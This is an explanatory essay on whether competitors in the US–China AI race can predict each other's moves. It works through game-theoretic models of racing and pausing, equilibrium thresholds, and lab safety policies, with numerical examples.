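# Whether the moves of rivals in the AI race can be predicted well enough to plan around

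## What a plan needs to know about rivals

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence, and the two governments compete as well. The best course for any one of them depends on what the others do. A company that holds back its next model to finish safety work may make everyone safer if its competitors hold back too, but may only fall behind if they don't. Planners in companies and governments therefore need some view of what rivals will do, though how accurate such views can be is an open question. Economists, psychologists and scholars of war have built tools for anticipating an opponent, including equilibrium analysis, laboratory experiments and forecasting.

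The question became pressing in 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who risk falling behind if they slow down and losing control if they press ahead. According to the article, they want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose a restraint they do not think they can safely adopt alone.

### The players

In the AI field, a lab is a company that develops the most capable models, and the frontier is the capability level of the most advanced developer. The main American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Prominent Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In September 2026, six firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super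 Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the White House as the five American labs and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The US and Chinese governments are also competitors, and each can change the rules for the labs under it. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a state programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

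Treating a lab as one player is a simplification. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind (Google's AI lab), OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), while investors push against slowing down.

### A game with two labs

Game theorists call any situation a game if several players make choices and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player.

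Suppose two labs must each either race, which means developing at full speed, or pause. Pausing is the extreme form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can catch up. Racing is worth 4 to a lab whatever the other lab does. Pausing is worth 10 to each lab if both pause, but 0 to a lab that pauses alone, because it loses ground without making the world safer.

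A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here the best response is to pause if the rival pauses (10 against 4) and to race if the rival races (4 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both players pausing is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both players racing.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where each lab chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If each lab pauses with probability 0.4, the other expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 from pausing, the same as from racing, so neither gains by changing its strategy. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium players reach when a game has several. The payoffs alone do not settle it here, because both labs prefer the outcome in which both pause, but racing is safer for a lab that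 doubts the other.

If one number changes, so that racing against a pausing rival has a payoff of 12, racing becomes the best response to whatever the rival does, and a planner doesn't need to forecast the rival's move. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the labs see themselves in something like it, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But in a strict prisoner's dilemma assurance doesn't help, since a lab that was certain its rival would pause would still race to get the 12. A lab that would pause if it could be sure of the other is playing the first game, where better information about the rival can change what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine for racing, can do that. Which game fits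 the race differs from one formal model to another.

### Pace, leader, next move, reaction

"Predicting a rival" can mean predicting at least four things: the overall pace of progress, who will lead, what a particular rival will do next, or how that rival will react to the planner's own move. Which of these a planner needs to predict depends on the plan, and a plan can be sound even if three of the four are unknown.

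Some rules can be written with little more than a forecast of how fast AI will advance. One proposed rule would impose a waiting period before any developer could use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Delaying one lab's pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, as Anthropic did in November 2026, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both estimates come from a model of how fast AI speeds up its own development. Someone drafting the waiting rule has to trust that model but doesn't need to know what a particular rival, such as xAI, plans to do.

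Planning around a lead requires knowing who has it and how large it is. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Roughly, these are models that could replace its whole research staff or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. Lifland's fallback if talks with China fail is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China, which requires measuring the gap even more precisely.

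A lab most needs to predict a rival's next move when both must decide at about the same time, as in a joint pause. The prediction matters less if the lab can wait and see. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risk landscape has changed. This plan needs no forecast because it responds to a release that has already happened, but it also means OpenAI would act late.

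The most ambitious plans depend on how rivals react. Amodei's "Race to the Top", which he sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), works only if other companies copy good practice. He says one way he encourages this is to ask new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take an interest in the practice. He adds that the method works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious before negotiating. Rendall and colleagues fear that an American sprint would provoke a Chinese one. Such claims are hard to check even afterwards, because nobody observes what the rival would have done otherwise.

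What a rival would do anyway is easy to confuse with how it would react to another company's move. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a worldwide slowdown but warned that a company which stopped alone would see its competitors race ahead, as Pigman (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. Those competitors might continue at their current pace, or they might speed up because a company had stepped aside. If they sped up, a three-month pause would set the company back more than three months relative to them.

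By then Anthropic had rebuilt its own policy around this worry. Under the earlier version, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic could keep that promise without forecasting what its rivals would do. It dropped the promise in the February 2026 version, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. The delays it now commits to depend on who is leading and how strong its competitors' safety measures are. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether those conditions hold, though it also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The new promise may well be more sensible, but Anthropic needs to know much more about its rivals to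 keep it.

### How accurate a forecast has to be

A forecast of a rival's moves is good enough to plan around if it lets the planner pick the better action, even if it isn't exact. How accurate it must be depends on the payoffs.

Suppose five labs play the small game, with the same invented numbers. A lab that races gets 4 whatever the others do. A lab that pauses gets 10 if all five pause and 0 otherwise. Let q be the chance that all four rivals pause. A lab that pauses then gets 10q on average, so pausing is the better choice only if 10q > 4, that is, if q is above 0.4.

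Forecasters will more naturally estimate a chance p for each rival. If the four decide independently, q = p⁴, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above about 0.80. If the four always move together, q = p, so p only has to be above 0.4. Racing yields 4 in every row below.

| Forecast that each rival pauses | Chance that all four pause, if independent | Pausing then pays | Chance that all four pause, if they move together | Pausing then pays |
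|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 85% | 0.52 | 5.2 | 0.85 | 8.5 |

A lab with four independent rivals should race if it thinks each has a 70% chance of pausing, but pause if it thinks the chance is 85%. Most people would call these forecasts similar, because in both of them each rival will probably pause. The required probability rises with the number of rivals. With eleven independent rivals, the lab should pause only if each has more than about a 92% chance of pausing.

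The correlation between rivals' choices matters as much as the forecast for any one of them. Suppose that with probability w a common cause, such as a government order or a shared scare, leads all four labs to make the same choice, and that otherwise they decide independently. If each rival has a 70% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is 0.7w + 0.24(1 − w), which passes 0.4 once w exceeds about 0.35. There is some evidence that rivals move together. Martin notes that in September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day with Amodei's call for a slowdown, though agreeing in public is much easier than stopping a training run.

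The choices could also be negatively correlated, for example if one lab races because the others have paused. But if each rival has an 85% chance of pausing, pausing does no worse than racing, however the choices are related. Each rival then has a 15% chance of racing, so the chance that at least one of them races is at most 4 × 15% = 60%, and q is at least 0.4. If each rival's chance of pausing is below 40%, racing is better however the choices are related. Between 40% and 85%, a planner has to know something about how the rivals' choices are related as well as about each rival.

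Forecast errors near the threshold do little harm. If the true probability for each independent rival is 82% and the forecast is 78%, the lab races when it should have paused and gives up about 0.5 in expected payoff. A lab that pauses on a forecast of 85% when the true probability is 70% gives up 1.6. Errors in the payoffs can do as much harm as errors in the probabilities. If the payoff from racing is 6 instead of 4, the threshold for independent rivals rises to about 88%, and a forecast of 85% no longer supports a pause.

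In the same example, if rivals can see the lab's choice before they make their own, the relevant q is the chance that all four pause *given that this lab has paused*. If its pause would raise each rival's chance of pausing from 70% to 85%, the lab should pause, but a forecast that ignored this influence would lead it to race.

### Whether "race" is the right word

Critics object to describing AI competition as a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), makes the fullest case. They first argue that AI competition has no finish line, so a country that gets ahead gains a temporary advantage and could win a lasting victory only by using it to conquer or disable the other side. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI with electricity. Edison grew rich, but the balance of power stayed the same, and every developed country now has electric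 light.

Arbel and Tokson's second point is that knowledge leaks, so a leader's speed also helps its followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which does extra computation before it answers. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. As an example of more direct copying, Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's account of campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, through more than 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They admit that some technologies do not leak like this. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and unwritten know-how.

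If they are right, it is more useful to forecast how long a lead will last before others match it than to forecast who will win. It may also be easier, because a follower's progress then depends partly on the leader's. A lead that rivals soon copy is worth less. If racing is worth 2 in the five-lab example, the threshold for independent rivals falls from about 0.80 to about 0.67, so the forecaster at 70% should now advise a pause.

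Leakage also produces one reaction that nobody has to decide on. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American labs would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. A planner can count on some of this slowdown without knowing anyone's intentions. How much is uncertain, because Arbel and Tokson themselves think that o1 moved the contest to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate and not just follow.

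Rivals may race even if racing does not benefit them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for the one who does it, but grants that the people involved are racing anyway. A forecaster who concludes that speed brings no benefit, and therefore predicts restraint, will be wrong about executives who believe that it does. A forecaster needs to predict what rivals believe they will gain or lose by racing, and what people say about the race can change those beliefs. Arbel and Tokson worry that describing AI development as a race could turn it into one, as each side mistakes the other's investment for hostile intent.

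This matters most for China. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the stronger versions of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West, and the companies actually racing to human-level AI are mostly American. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also did not think that the US and China were in such a race. If so, China's past conduct is a weak guide to how it would respond to an all-out American effort.

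The case against calling AI development a "race" is weakest where AI improves itself, because a lead could then compound before anyone copied it. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the chance that one state would gain a decisive advantage this way. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity will set the limits, and that competitors will catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. They wrote in May 2026, and by September Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building its own successors. The labs were still only months apart that November, but a three-month gap means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. A planner who measures a lead in months therefore also needs to forecast the pace of progress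 to know how large the lead is in capability.

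## What game-theoretic models of the AI race predict

A two-lab game with invented payoffs shows why a rival's choice matters, but not which choice to expect. Formal models of the AI race instead derive the payoffs from assumptions about speed, danger and the value of winning. The basic versions also assume that the players know each other's situation and can see what the others do, which should make prediction as easy as it will ever be. But some of these models have one equilibrium and others have several, and changing a single assumption can change the prediction from racing to restraint.

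### Cutting safety to win

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents it, several competitors each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of avoiding disaster if that competitor wins. Precautions slow a competitor down, so each has a reason to cut them, and its cuts push the others to do the same. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a rival's victory seems to a competitor compared with a disaster. A leader well ahead of the field can be careful and still expect to win, but a leader whose close rival feels strong enmity cannot, because that rival will take large risks to overtake it.

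In this model, better forecasts would not necessarily make the race safer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that knowing too much about a rival's progress can raise the chance of catastrophe. Competitors have the strongest reason to skimp on safety when they learn that they are neck and neck.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models labs competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Each lab splits limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a lab's chance of being first, while spending more on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. As more labs enter, each puts a larger share into speed. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more labs therefore brings AGI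 sooner and makes it more dangerous.

In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a lab when the number of labs is below a critical market size. Labs still race above that size, even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hits a lab whether or not it took part, so the lab may as well take part and hope to win.

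An example with invented numbers makes this easier to understand. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well and nothing to the losers, a catastrophe is worth −500 to every lab, and whoever wins has a 20% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20, a rival's win is worth −0.2 × 500 = −100, and a world without AGI is worth 0. A lab with no rivals would therefore not build AGI, but a lab that is sure somebody will build it would prefer to be the winner, by a margin of 80.

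The expected loss of 100 from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. If the loss from a catastrophe were 5,000 instead of 500, the margin would still be 80. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its whole argument on this cancellation. If it holds, convincing executives that the danger is terrible will not slow them down.

Severity cancels out only if every winner is equally dangerous, so it matters again when a lab's own conduct changes the risk. Suppose a lab can win only by cutting safety until its own chance of causing a catastrophe is 35%. Winning is then worth 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 500 = −110, and the lab should let its more careful rival win.

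Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also predict that if one lab credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors will slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In their model, giving each lab more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of labs is below the critical market size, because each lab has room for safety work alongside capability work, but above that size it can make AGI more dangerous. A government that rations computing power therefore has to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size.

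The effect of the number of labs is disputed, and one economist has published on both sides. In Polborn (2025), players compete for a prize without knowing how much activity will set off a disaster. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the outcome less reckless. The conclusion that fewer labs would be safer therefore holds for races in which labs divide their budgets between speed and safety, but not for every kind of race.

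### How far labs go before they stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask how far the frontier advances before labs that would prefer a joint pause stop.

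In one model of the race, two labs advance at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. Each lab sees immediately when the other stops. A lab's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either lab is still advancing, a disaster can strike that ends all profits forever. The rate of disaster, called the hazard, depends on the level of the frontier and never falls as the frontier rises. Once both labs have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

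If a lab's rival has already stopped, advancing a little further raises all the lab's future profits by some percentage but exposes all of them to the hazard. The lab continues as long as the percentage gain exceeds the hazard and stops when the two are equal. Both bounds on the frontier come from this rule.

The upper bound, or ceiling, is the level at which gain and hazard are equal for two tied labs. Suppose both labs have reached it. If one stops, continuing alone is no longer worthwhile for the other, which stops at once. A lab that stops here therefore knows that its rival will follow. The best outcome for a lab that continues is to run ahead of a rival that stands still, since a rival that keeps moving reduces its profit and prolongs the danger. At this level, even that is a losing choice. Both labs therefore prefer to stop, and the frontier does not pass the ceiling in any equilibrium.

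Fudenberg and Koh point out that the argument extends to more than two labs. The first lab to stop knows that the others will see it stop. Each of the others can reason the same way about the labs still racing, down to the last lab, which prefers to stop anyway.

The lower bound is the level at which a lab would stop if its rival never advanced. The model assumes that a lab's percentage gain from advancing is never smaller when its rival is more advanced. The last lab still advancing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had never advanced, so it will not stop below the lower bound. The two labs also will not stop below it at the same time, because either would gain by continuing once the other had stopped.

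The interval can be wide even in a simple case. Suppose two labs divide a fixed prize, and a lab at level x with a rival at level y gets the share eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ), a standard "logit" formula for contests. A lab's percentage gain from advancing then equals its rival's share, because that is all it has left to win. Suppose also that the hazard at level t is 0.1t. Two labs at the same level get half each, so the ceiling solves 0.5 = 0.1t, which gives t = 5. The floor is where a lab stops if its rival is at level zero, so it solves 1/(eᵗ + 1) = 0.1t, which gives t ≈ 1.6. The frontier therefore stops between about 1.6 and 5 in every equilibrium.

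If the frontier ends at T, the chance of a disaster before the labs stop is 1 − exp(−0.05T²), which is about 12% at the floor and 71% at the ceiling. Since the prize is fixed, the two labs together gain nothing from advancing. The table shows how the interval changes when the hazard doubles, and when shares respond twice as strongly to a lead.

| Case | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster at the floor | At the ceiling |
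|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 0.1t | 1.6 | 5 | 12% | 71% |
| Hazard 0.2t | 1.2 | 2.5 | 13% | 46% |
| Hazard 0.1t, shares twice as sensitive to a lead | 1.3 | 10 | 8% | 99% |

In this model, a more dangerous technology can be less likely to end in disaster, because the labs stop sooner. Fiercer rivalry raises the highest point at which a lab would stop and slightly lowers the lowest. The lowest point falls because a lab far ahead of a rival at zero already has almost the whole prize, so it gains little by continuing.

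Fudenberg and Koh prove that, within the interval, either both labs stop together at the ceiling, or one stops first and the other continues alone to some level below the ceiling. Because the labs are identical, the model has an equilibrium in which lab 1 stops first and a mirror image in which lab 2 does. A planner at one lab can therefore work out the ceiling and still not know whether to expect its rival to stop first.

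The ceiling also depends on both labs seeing each other clearly and trusting each other to act rationally. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing forever becomes an equilibrium when news of a stop travels slowly enough. The ceiling further depends on stops being permanent, but real pauses are temporary, as Anthropic's six-week delay was.

### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

Two months later, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) let each lab choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A lab's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or institutional preparation, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can end both labs' profits, and the hazard does not fall as the gap widens. Unlike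 in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause does not end the danger immediately, because a frontier already above the threshold stays risky until the threshold catches up.

A lab's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so if both labs advance equally, both profits rise.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. In the first, both labs race whatever happens. In the second, tied labs move along the safety threshold at speed g, a lab that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait for it. They summarise the danger with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard under which racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as under the true hazard, which may rise.

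In one of the paper's numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and labs discount the future at a rate of 3. If two tied labs both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, without risk. If both race, their profits grow at 1, but they face the hazard. Racing together therefore beats pacing together if the effective hazard is below 0.5, or in general below (1 − g)(α − β). A lab that races can secure at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, so below this cutoff permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not an equilibrium outcome.

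The second cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival races regardless of what the leader does. Slowing to the pace of safety loses the leader (1 − g)α = 1 in growth, so slowing for a while benefits it only if the effective hazard is above 1. Above that cutoff, racing unconditionally is no longer an equilibrium. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, the harm a lab avoids when its rival also slows down.

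When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 0.9, tied labs at the threshold earn 0.40 per unit of current profit if they pace forever and 0.345 if they race forever, so both would rather pace. But in a case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, a leader that paces alone gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, because it gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead. Here too, the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the labs will reach.

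Where the labs start also matters. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, tied labs following the pacing strategies will pause only while the frontier is less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Beyond that, they race because waiting for safety to catch up is not worth it. Labs that would have paced from the beginning may therefore not return to pacing once they have gone too far above the threshold.

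These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current position. If labs can also respond to the history of play, perpetual racing remains the only outcome when the hazard is low and labs discount the future heavily enough. In the middle region, more outcomes become possible. For some payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which the labs take turns advancing and both do better than by pacing.

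### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Models of the United States and China mostly reduce the race to a few choices, and researchers disagree about which game the two countries are playing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each country choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the greater risk.

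If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also brings the loss c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so accelerating brings the same gain with no added loss and is always the best response. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, accelerating is best in both cases and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 25, restraint is the best response to restraint, and there are two equilibria, as in the pausing game with two labs.

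In a multi-round version, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn interim returns until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if it brings higher interim returns and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks. The outcome of their game is worse if the countries see them differently. If one government thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 25, the first accelerates whatever the second does, the second's best response is to accelerate too, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. To predict this race, a planner needs to know what the less worried government believes.

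*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar condition with a shorter argument. If the winner controls its AI, it gains W and the loser loses W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, the result is doom for everyone and each side loses D. Building while the other side refrains is worthwhile only if (1 − p)W exceeds pD, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once p passes W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay responds to Hunter Ash, a writer who had claimed that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", which would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

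The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, because a side can't lose to a rival that isn't building. A greater fear of losing therefore leaves mutual restraint an equilibrium, but each side needs more confidence that the other will refrain. Suppose W is 10, D is 90 and p is 20%. If the harm from losing is 10, a side should refrain when it thinks the probability that the other will refrain is above 44%. If the harm is 40, that threshold rises to 67%.

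According to the essay, most heads of Western labs take doom seriously enough to be in the second kind of game. It cites Amodei and Elon Musk, who have put the chance of doom at 10% or more. One commenter objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, for instance to a decision-maker who would otherwise age and die. The essay's author replied that governments don't think about life extension in this context, but conceded that lab chiefs very well might. The payoffs W and D depend on what particular people care about, so nobody can settle the question by measuring them.

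Roussel and colleagues go further and find conditions in which mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. A state that races against a pausing rival is more likely to win, but not certain to.

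When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Both states race if C is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both pause if it is above about 8.9 times. Between the thresholds, both outcomes are equilibria. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. With a 5% risk from racing instead of 15%, they become about 2.9 and 5.2. The 15% is based on the paper's interpretation of surveys of AI researchers, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

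A large lead can make the two states act differently. If one state is ahead by 0.3 on the model's scale, it pauses at any positive C because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races unless C exceeds about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion", and a forecaster who expected both states to act alike in it would be wrong about one of them.

The table sets out when each outcome is an equilibrium.

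| Model | Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if | Mutual racing is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | c is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B) | always |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | p is at least W/(W + D) | always |
| Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states | C is at least 1.6 | C is at most 8.9 |
| Fudenberg and Koh, labs tied at the safety threshold | effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) | effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α |

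In every row of the middle column, restraint can hold if the expected harm from racing outweighs what a player gains by racing against a restrained rival. The last column varies because the models make different assumptions about what happens when one player slows down alone. Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country imposes the full cost on both. The LessWrong essay assumes that a side that builds alone always succeeds. Under either assumption, restraint by one side removes none of the danger, so racing is always the best response to racing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, an evenly matched state that pauses alone still has about an 18% chance of winning, and it wins safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down holds back the frontier until its rival catches up. In both of these models, one side's restraint adds some safety, which is worth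 falling behind for if the danger is great enough.

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also has both all-safe and all-unsafe equilibria when the maximum disaster risk is between about 52% and 92%.

Which of these assumptions suits the real race depends on who is slowing down. If five labs are within months of each other, a pause by one of them hardly delays progress at the frontier, and the "always" in the table is close to the truth. The other assumption fits better when a lab has a long lead or a government can slow several labs at once.

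Much of the remaining disagreement concerns how much winning the race would be worth. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), another RAND study, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the US and China that ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding AGI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes each side more aggressive. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative risks from misuse, loss of control and proliferation. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that the case for racing is structured as a prisoner's dilemma but rejects its payoffs, arguing that advocates overestimate the benefits of winning, underestimate the dangers and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

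Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and new government safety institutes. This is decent evidence of growing concern but weak evidence that either government has passed a threshold, because the threshold depends on the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and governments may have raised their estimates of both.

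### Points, bounds and directions

A point prediction names a single outcome, such as "both countries accelerate". Abraham and colleagues' model yields one if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But with the numbers above, the cutoff is at c = 16, so an estimate of 15 gives a confident forecast of racing and an estimate of 17 gives two equilibria. Nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that precisely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the hurdle that governs racing into parts due to discounting, the risk that one lab's speed imposes on others, and the contest between labs, and it estimates each part for a calibrated period of rapid AI progress. Such estimates help, but where there are two equilibria, even perfect estimates would not yield a point prediction.

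In the logit example, a planner can rely on the frontier stopping between 1.6 and 5 without knowing which equilibrium the labs are in or which of them will stop first. Such bounds are most useful for ruling plans out. A regulator could reject any safety plan that works only if the labs stop before 1.6. It could also prepare for a frontier at 5. But the planner still has to trust the model's payoffs and hazard, and a range of 12% to 71% for the chance of disaster is too wide to settle whether the race is tolerable.

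Predicting the direction of a change requires the fewest numerical estimates. Abraham's and Roussel's models both imply that restraint is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI should help, whatever the exact payoffs. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard never raises either bound. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing.

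That last result describes which equilibria exist, not exactly what labs will do. If the effective hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in the example with cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, racing is still an equilibrium, and labs that expect each other to race have no reason to change. The forecast changes only when the hazard ends up on the other side of a cutoff. With a constant hazard of 0.9, speeding up safety research from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard instead grows slowly in proportion to the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed.

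The models also predict opposite effects from some of the same changes. Adding labs raises the danger in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and lowers it in Polborn's. Better information about rivals raises the danger in the 2016 model, where competitors choose their safety level once and cannot respond afterwards. In *Racing to Ruin*, immediate observation keeps the frontier below the ceiling, because a lab that stops knows its rival will see it and stop too. A planner deciding whether labs should publish more about their progress therefore has to ask first whether rivals could still change course after reading what was published.

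## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

The models of the race described so far are small enough to solve on paper. They have two players or several similar ones, and a formula gives every payoff. A more realistic model would have more players, with different aims and more options. Computer scientists have strong evidence that finding a single equilibrium of a large game can take an impractical amount of time, although one always exists, even when every payoff is known. If computers can't find an equilibrium fast enough to be useful, labs and governments probably won't reach one either.

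### Why an equilibrium always exists

In 1951 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. He relied on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which implies that a continuous function from a square to itself leaves at least one point where it is. The same holds for cubes of any dimension. The players' probabilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and a suitable function shifts each player's probabilities towards options that would give that player a better result. Any point this function leaves in place is an equilibrium.

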